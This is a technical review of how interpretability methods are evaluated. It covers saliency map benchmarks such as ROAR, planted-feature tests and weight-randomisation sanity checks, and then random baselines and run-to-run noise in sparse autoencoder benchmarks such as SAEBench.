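Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a network can infer scattered deleted pixels but not a whole missing region. Maps that mark large, connected areas therefore score better on ROAR. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring existing maps, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce how much the outline of the deleted pixels reveals about the class.

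They also give a two-pixel example in which the label always equals the first pixel. The network sometimes relies on the first pixel and sometimes on the second, and a correct map highlights whichever one it relies on. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a better ROAR result, because deleting that pixel always destroys the information about the label, even though this map contains no information about the network.

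This casts some doubt on the good results from 2018 as well as the poor ones. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Removing compact areas may explain some of the lead these two methods had. Deleting scattered pixels at random was also a weak baseline for them, and a fairer one would delete random areas as compact as those the method marks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each map is beside its ROAR result, rather than abandoning ROAR.

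### Planting a feature the network must use

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown ground truth by changing the data before training. In their motivating example, a hospital that treats more cancer patients than others stamps the time in a corner of its chest X-rays. A network might learn to predict cancer from the stamp, and a good map should then highlight the stamp.

A network trained on stamped images could still rely on the medical signs, so Zhou and colleagues also reassigned the labels. If each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one, a network that ignores the stamp has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$ that is 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the stamp.

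They applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species. In each of 100 runs, they randomised the labels and altered one class with a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured the share of attribution that fell within the altered region. This share should be close to 100%, while a random map would give the region a share equal to the fraction of the image it covers.

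SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in informative regions that covered 40% of the image. That is well above chance, but the rest fell on pixels that carried no information about the label. The maps also tended to show a watermark better than its absence, even though a network can correctly classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, which is unhelpful for people trying to discover artefacts they haven't noticed.

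In another of their experiments, the original features kept some predictive value. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley axioms imply that the planted region should get at least $1.5-r$ of the credit, or 70% when $r=0.8$. SHAP approximates Shapley values, but the credit it gave the region fell as expected with rising $r$ only when the artefact was a watermark, not for the other kinds of artefact.

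Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights on text. These weights determine how much a network draws on each word, and many people had read them as explanations. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it had to be using the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

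A harder version of this experiment shows the value of repeating a training run. The researchers made the articles informative in the first half of each review and uninformative in the second. In the first network they trained, all the attention went to the informative articles. They then trained ten more networks. Across all 11, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, and every network was over 97% accurate.

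A reasonable objection to planted features is that accuracy depends only on the network's answers, while many maps describe its class scores. If an irrelevant patch of sky lowers the score for one class from 0.99 to 0.95, the answer stays the same, and a map that marks the sky is correct about the network. Zhou and colleagues reply that such distractions account for at most 5% of errors, but that figure also covers only answers. The best possible result for a map could therefore be somewhat below 100%, though this could hardly explain why methods perform so differently on the same network.

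### Precision and recall on synthetic images

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated pictures of simple cells, each with a correct map. Some cells differ only in whether they contain a bar, others in the colour of their border or their number of tails. The correct map marks both the distinguishing feature and the rest of the cell. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are in the correct map, and recall is the share of the correct map's pixels that the method highlights.

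Eight methods generally had low recall on three networks, because many maps traced the borders of a cell and left its body blank. Deconvolution, an older method, had relatively high recall only because it covered the image with artefacts, which lowered its precision.

Low recall is weak evidence against a method in this test. A network can tell a cell with one tail from a cell with three without using the cell's body, and a faithful map would then leave the body out. Tjoa and Guan designed the correct maps to match human intuition, so a difference between a method's map and the correct one could come from the method or from the network. Precision is less affected, because pixels outside the cell don't affect its type.

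### Suppressor variables

Even an irrelevant pixel can be useful to a network. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and $n$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network receives two inputs,

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The second input, $x_2$, contains no information about the label on its own, but subtracting it from the first input gives $y$ exactly. Such a variable is called a suppressor. In a photograph, the network might use part of the background to estimate the lighting and correct the brightness of the object in front.

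The gradient of $x_1-x_2$ is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, so a gradient map shows them as equally important. Whether this is a mistake depends on what "important" means. Accuracy is 100% with both inputs, 84% with only $x_1$, and 50% with only $x_2$. Under ROAR, $x_2$ would be important, because deleting it lowers accuracy by 16 points. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) requires an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, so any attribution to $x_2$ counts as a false positive.

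Each definition suits a different user. An engineer who wants to know what could break the network needs a map that highlights $x_2$, but that map would mislead a doctor who uses it as a guide to the signs of a disease. Two benchmarks can therefore rate the same map in opposite ways, even if neither contains an error.

Clark and colleagues built their benchmark from noisy images of T-shaped or L-shaped Tetris blocks. They tested 16 attribution methods on four classification problems, using three types of network. In one version, each background pixel was independent noise. In another, they blurred the noise, so pixels beside a block carried information about the noise on top of it and became suppressors. Most methods did worse on the blurred backgrounds, and no method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which their inventors had designed partly to handle suppressors, did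 well when the task was linear but poorly when the blocks moved and rotated.

In two of the problems with blurred backgrounds, a plain edge filter outperformed nearly every attribution method. This needs some caution, at least for the problem with moving blocks, because the networks needed very clear blocks to learn that task, and sharp shapes on a smooth background are ideal for an edge filter. Clark and colleagues advise taking those results "with a pinch of salt".

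### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no ground truth. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

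Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM showed no change, however much of the network the researchers randomized. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. When they used absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once.

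Multiplying gradients by the input image can make unrelated maps correlate strongly when their signs are ignored. For example, suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with a value of 0, and the rest are equally bright. If the image is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random gradients, both maps are zero on the same 80% of pixels. The rank correlation between their absolute values is then about 0.98, entirely because of the image. If positive and negative gradients are equally likely, the correlation between the signed maps is zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test when the signs are kept.

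Binder and colleagues found two further problems. One is that noise passes easily. The test often compares maps with a structural similarity index, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their success may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

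The other problem is that randomising layers from the top down leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, even the output can stay similar. When the team randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

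Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by covering parts of the image with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), both of which did badly under scrambling, did much better than the gradient methods on this test. Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, although the argument about noise does not depend on it. Binder and colleagues did not retrain the network, so the objection that led Hooker and colleagues to ROAR applies, even if blurred patches look more natural than grey pixels.

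The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test with two objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the result was no reason to prefer either method.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that noise no longer earns credit, and scrambles the layers from the input upwards. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of a map, calculated as the entropy of a histogram of its scores, for the trained network and again for a fully random one:

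$$q=\frac{\xi(\text{random})-\xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}.$$

A faithful map should become more complex when the network's output becomes random, making $q$ positive.

Smoothing hurt the gradient methods most and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on Efficient MPRT, reversing the 2018 order. Every method's explanations changed somewhat when the network was randomized, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the basic test of depending on the network's weights.

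The repaired tests are not fully reliable either. A map of pure noise still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP in some settings, though by small margins. The team also scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under major ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new ones between 0.53 and 0.74. A map that doesn't change at all after scrambling still has a serious problem, but the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

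### Rankings depend on the benchmark

Studies that compare many metrics find the same instability. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that different metrics seem to measure different properties of an attribution map, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another. Methods with attractive theoretical guarantees did not always outperform methods that need less computation.

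*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that combines 17 methods and 20 metrics with various networks and kinds of data, for 7,560 combinations in all. The metrics conflicted often enough that a ranking based on a few of them could easily be misleading. None of the related earlier studies had included Expected Gradients, the method that came out best overall.

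In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had radiologists outline signs of disease on chest X-rays for CheXlocalize. They compared these outlines with maps from seven attribution methods and with outlines by other radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them located disease significantly less well than the radiologists did. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities.

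This is good evidence that doctors should not use such maps to find disease, but weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the network, which may have relied on something other than the abnormality. If a network diagnosed cancer from a time stamp in the corner of the image, a faithful map would mark the stamp and score zero against the radiologists' outlines.

### Clinical records and transformers

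Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-tested attribution methods on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three types of network to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, giving nine pairs of network and task. For each method, they measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the features it ranked as relevant, and how far it fell when they removed the others. For a good method, the first drop should be large and the second small. They combined the two drops into a single score and compared it with the score of a random ranking.

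| Method | Pairs in which it beat a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than random deletion on photographs in the 2018 study, but never in Fan and colleagues' tests. However, Fan and colleagues did not retrain their networks. The basic methods in the 2018 study also seemed to work until the researchers retrained, so the two results are compatible. The data are also very different. A laboratory value in a patient's record, unlike a pixel, has no near-identical neighbours that can stand in for it.

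The networks behind these scores also vary in quality. For ketoacidosis, which is rare, all three networks were over 99% accurate, but their F1 scores were 0.17 or lower, so they were poor at identifying patients who had it. A map can be faithful to a poor network, but these three of the nine pairs provide little evidence about how well the methods explain a useful one. SHAP and LIME can also be slow enough to matter in practice. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME.

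The results for attention are compatible with the beer-review experiment, though they seem to reverse it, because the two used different calculations. Zhou and colleagues read the attention weights directly. Gradient-weighted attention, a method by Chefer and colleagues, multiplies these weights by gradients, so a word or a laboratory test that receives attention without affecting the output gets little credit. This method beat Integrated Gradients in four of the six pairs where the network had attention layers, and it was about 15 times faster. Raw attention can therefore be a poor explanation on its own and still be useful as part of a better one.

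GIM, a 2025 method developed for large language models, did not transfer as well. When one part of a language model's attention changes, other parts tend to compensate, which hides the importance of the first. GIM alters the gradient calculation to correct for this. It had outperformed many alternatives on language models, but on clinical records it did worse than a random ranking in two of nine pairs and showed no overall advantage. Fan and colleagues suggest that the benefit may appear only in transformers much larger than theirs.

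*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 scrambling test to HiT, a vision transformer built to show how much each patch of an image contributes. HiT's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised, which the paper presents as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion needs more support after the work of Binder and colleagues, because a map of random noise would also have passed the test. Training HiT on images with a planted watermark and randomised labels would test the claim more directly.

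## Sparse autoencoders, random baselines and measurement noise

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by scrambling a network's weights and checking whether the maps changed. Researchers have since run similar tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs trained on language models with random weights, and SAEs with some of their own parts fixed at random values, often score nearly as well as ordinary ones. A 2026 audit found that some SAE scores vary so much between identical runs that small differences between SAEs can't be distinguished from noise.

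### How an SAE is trained and scored

An SAE takes a model's activation vector $x$ at one token and turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when a feature fires, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

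$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

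The training objective doesn't reward features for being used by the model or for being understandable to people. Researchers hope that such features are the most efficient way to reconstruct the activations, and they use other scores to check. The simplest is explained variance, the share of the variation in $x$ that the reconstruction captures. Most of the others come from SAEBench, a collection of tests that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls the de facto standard.

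| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict from a feature's written label whether the feature fires |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a probe detects a concept using only the best one or few features |
| RAVEL | Whether changing feature values alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and leaves other facts alone |
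| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a probe from relying on a misleading clue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting a few features damages the probe for one class but not the probes for similar classes |

For SCR, researchers might train a probe to recognise doctors on data in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. They then delete the $N$ features most closely associated with gender and measure how much this narrows the accuracy gap between the probe and one trained on unbiased data. For TPP, they train probes for four professions and delete the $N$ features that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other three.

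### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on trained and untrained Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of untrained model. In two of these, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. One version also randomized the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while the other kept the original embeddings. The third was Pythia before its first training step. They also ran a control in which a trained model received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

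They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, a test in which a language model judges whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in small models. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

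One possible reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure of the text. If an embedding is a sum of concept directions, $x=\sum_i c_i d_i$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=\sum_i c_i\,(Wd_i).$$

The directions are different, but the strengths $c_i$ are the same, so an SAE may still find a feature that fires on a particular word. Real transformers also contain nonlinear operations, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks kept this structure too and sometimes made it sparser. A label such as "the word *average*" could then be perfectly accurate for an untrained model, so a high score doesn't show that the model has learned something.

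Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is zero if the feature fires on a single token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to stay low. They therefore claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show what SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

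The automated labelling process may also be partly responsible for the result. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers held this view but still considered the result valid.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines, all trained on the same 500 million tokens:

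- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The third design came from observing an SAE during training. After 5% of training, its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final 0.86, although most of its directions had hardly changed.

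In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). The baseline scores come from more than one baseline, and the full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show which one produced each score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
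|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAE on sparse probing but was far behind on causal editing, whereas the soft-frozen decoder was close on causal editing and far behind on sparse probing. An SAE can therefore do well on either test without being fully trained, but none of these baselines did well on every measure. The frozen encoder was much harder to interpret, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Across three combinations of model and layer, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

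The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because every feature can turn a long way towards a meaningful direction. A feature whose cosine with its starting direction is 0.8 can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any random starting direction, which makes an exact match very unlikely but still allows a partial one.

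Their results with tighter limits suggest that this freedom matters for causal editing. The last row of the table below shows the frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random. In the earlier table, its random directions were drawn to match the spread of real activations.

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
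| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Causal editing gets worse as the directions are constrained more tightly, while sparse probing hardly changes. Chanin's audit helps explain the difference. It compared an ordinary SAE with two damaged copies, one with its decoder directions shuffled among the features and one with all its weights randomised but the same average number of active features.

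| Score | Ordinary SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and interpretability depend only on when features fire, so shuffling the directions makes no difference. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still train its encoder, which is the part these two scores test. Its similar scores to a trained SAE are therefore weak evidence that a meaningless SAE would do equally well. The fully random SAE did worse on every score, although the gap on TPP was small compared with that score's noise.

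Even so, the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.744 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ordinary SAE is 0.358 above chance, and the random one is 0.244 above, or 68% as much. With thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by accident. A paper that compares its SAE only with guessing will attribute its entire margin over chance to training.

Some metrics are no higher for trained SAEs than for untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on annotated photographs. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one metric, CKNNA.

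### Good reconstruction without the right features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

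When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 true features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

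A rough calculation shows that a large random dictionary can rebuild most of a vector without containing any of the directions that produced it. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically accounts for about a tenth of its squared length. A program that picks 20 directions one after another, each time removing a tenth of what is left, ends with $0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$ of the squared length unexplained.

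The test is limited because its artificial features were independent of one another, whereas concepts in text often occur together. TopK's success also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one. On SynthSAEBench, a more realistic artificial dataset by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, TopK was again the best of the four at recovering features.

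SAEs with similar scores can also learn different features in real models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Many of their SAEBench scores were close to those of the SAEs trained on 500 million. The paper counted two features as a close match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

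Two thirds of the features matched even at 5 million tokens under a looser criterion, which required only that the encoder and decoder give the same partner. Some of this agreement may come from shared starting weights rather than from training. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the partners have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless the two runs began from the same random weights.

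### SAEs against ordinary probes

Beating a random baseline shows that an SAE has learned something, but a user also needs to know whether it works better than simpler tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing probes trained on SAE features with probes trained directly on the model's activations.

They chose four difficult conditions: few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. These conditions should suit SAEs, because if one feature already represents the concept, a probe has less to learn and less opportunity to fit noise. According to Chanin's summary, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce or noisy and when the data shifted. A team at Google DeepMind obtained a similar result on a safety-related probing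 task in 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

An SAE probe has a built-in disadvantage because it can use only what the encoder kept, and even the trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues left about 15% of the variance in Gemma's layer 12 unexplained. The comparison is therefore a fair test of SAEs as detectors for a concept someone has already named and labelled. It is a weaker test of how useful they are for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, because an ordinary probe can't be trained without labels.

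### The dead-salmon argument and the defence of SAEs

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, and cites SAE features from transformers with random weights as an example.

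Correcting for the number of tests would not be enough here, because the random SAE's probing accuracy is so far above chance that it would remain significant after any such correction. The paper proposes comparing the real network with randomised ones. If researchers use 20 randomised networks and the real one outperforms all of them, the p-value is $1/21\approx0.048$. They can also choose a milder form of randomisation to suit the claim. Scrambling a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, and using a partly trained model shows how much of a result was already present early in training.

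The strongest defense of SAEs is that these tests measure averages. Whether the average is low or high, the evidence for a particular feature has to come from testing its effect by intervention. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. Earlier studies also found larger differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their interpretability scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

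The tests matter little for some uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which would include browsing SAE features for ideas to test on the model itself.

Other users need features for a particular task and can test directly how well they work for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items in collections such as knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics, giving rare features more weight. The best of several simpler transformations of the activations performed as well as the SAE features, or better, on only two knowledge-graph tasks. On the mathematical libraries Metamath and HOL Light, all of the simpler transformations performed much worse than the SAE features.

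The study also compared the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size. It set the rule for interpreting the result in advance, so that researchers could not decide afterward how large a gap was enough. For the claim in the title to stand, the SAE had to be significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary was about as good in at least eight, the study would attribute the result to the weighting of rare features instead. The random dictionary was an imperfect match for the SAE because 11% of its features never fired on a sample of text and it used one firing threshold for all features, while the SAE had a separate threshold for each.

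The evidence on steering is disputed. Wu and colleagues found in the AxBench benchmark that SAEs were worse than prompting and other simple methods, while a reply listed in *Methodological disaster zone* argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. None of these defences justifies treating a high average score as proof that each feature is a concept the model uses.

### How much scores vary when nothing changes

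Even a comparison with a good baseline is useful only if the difference is larger than the noise in the score. Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, measured that noise by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE, published in Google's Gemma Scope collection, has about 65,000 features and is for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The seeds affect choices such as which examples a probe trains on and which features a language model labels.

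Suppose someone tests two SAEs once each. If a score has variance $\sigma^2$ between runs, the difference between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$, because the errors of both contribute. With $\sigma$ known, chance alone would produce a difference larger than $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time. But Chanin had to estimate $\sigma$ from five runs, and an estimate from so few could easily be too low. The $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776. If $s$ is the measured standard deviation, the minimum reliable difference is

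$$|\Delta|^*=2.776\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s.$$

For TPP with 50 features deleted, $s$ is 0.021, so the minimum is 0.083, while the average score is 0.094. If one SAE had the average score, another would have to score almost twice as high for a single run of each to show that it was better.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
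| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

At the usual TPP setting, which deletes 10 features, the average score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010. The minimum reliable difference is therefore 0.039, so even a drop from the average to zero would be too small to detect reliably by comparing one run with another.

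The published SAEBench scores reproduced well. For a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin's averages were within 0.012 of the official results on every metric except SCR with 500 features deleted, which was 0.042 lower. The noise pattern was much the same for SAEs on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but the standard deviations differed by up to a factor of two. The thresholds are therefore rules of thumb for other SAEs.

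### Why TPP and SCR fail

Averaging many runs would reduce the noise in TPP and SCR. But two further experiments suggest that these scores measure the wrong thing, which averaging would not fix.

In the first, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, whose artificial activations come from 16,384 known features. The features vary in how often they fire, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each, paired their directions with the true ones, and measured each SAE's true quality by the average cosine similarity. A good benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measure does. The table gives the rank correlations with true quality, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

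| Benchmark | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 and 16 used) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting of 10 features, TPP has no relation to SAE quality. The correlation rises to 0.42 when the test concerns rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, but results on those features should not indicate how well the SAEs learned the others. SCR looks reasonable when 10 features are deleted, but it ranks better SAEs lower when 500 are deleted. Even with 10, it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE built from the true features. Across variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

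For the second experiment, Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma and scored them at intervals during training. With 500 features deleted, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, which would imply that the SAEs were getting worse. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell even at its usual setting. Reconstruction, probing and interpretability all improved over the same period, which suggests that the scores are faulty. Longer training might have improved those properties at the expense of others, but the tests on artificial data show independently that both scores can be higher for worse SAEs. Chanin recommends using neither score.

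### The measure that held up best

The most reliable score of SAE quality was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, so the quirks of any one dataset matter less. It also uses cross-validation to set the strength of the probe's regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Scores improved steadily during training, and the differences between four clearly different SAEs were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. That ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, but only 1.8 for automated interpretability.

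Researchers usually need to compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each and calculated how much of the variation in 34 scores came from the design rather than the training seed or the checkpoint. Only seven scores clearly reflected the design: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and the combined RAVEL score. The design still accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in sae-probes, and about a tenth in the usual versions of TPP and SCR.

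The scores also ranked the similar SAEs less consistently. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four clearly different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones, so a team could probably find some score on which its own design came first.

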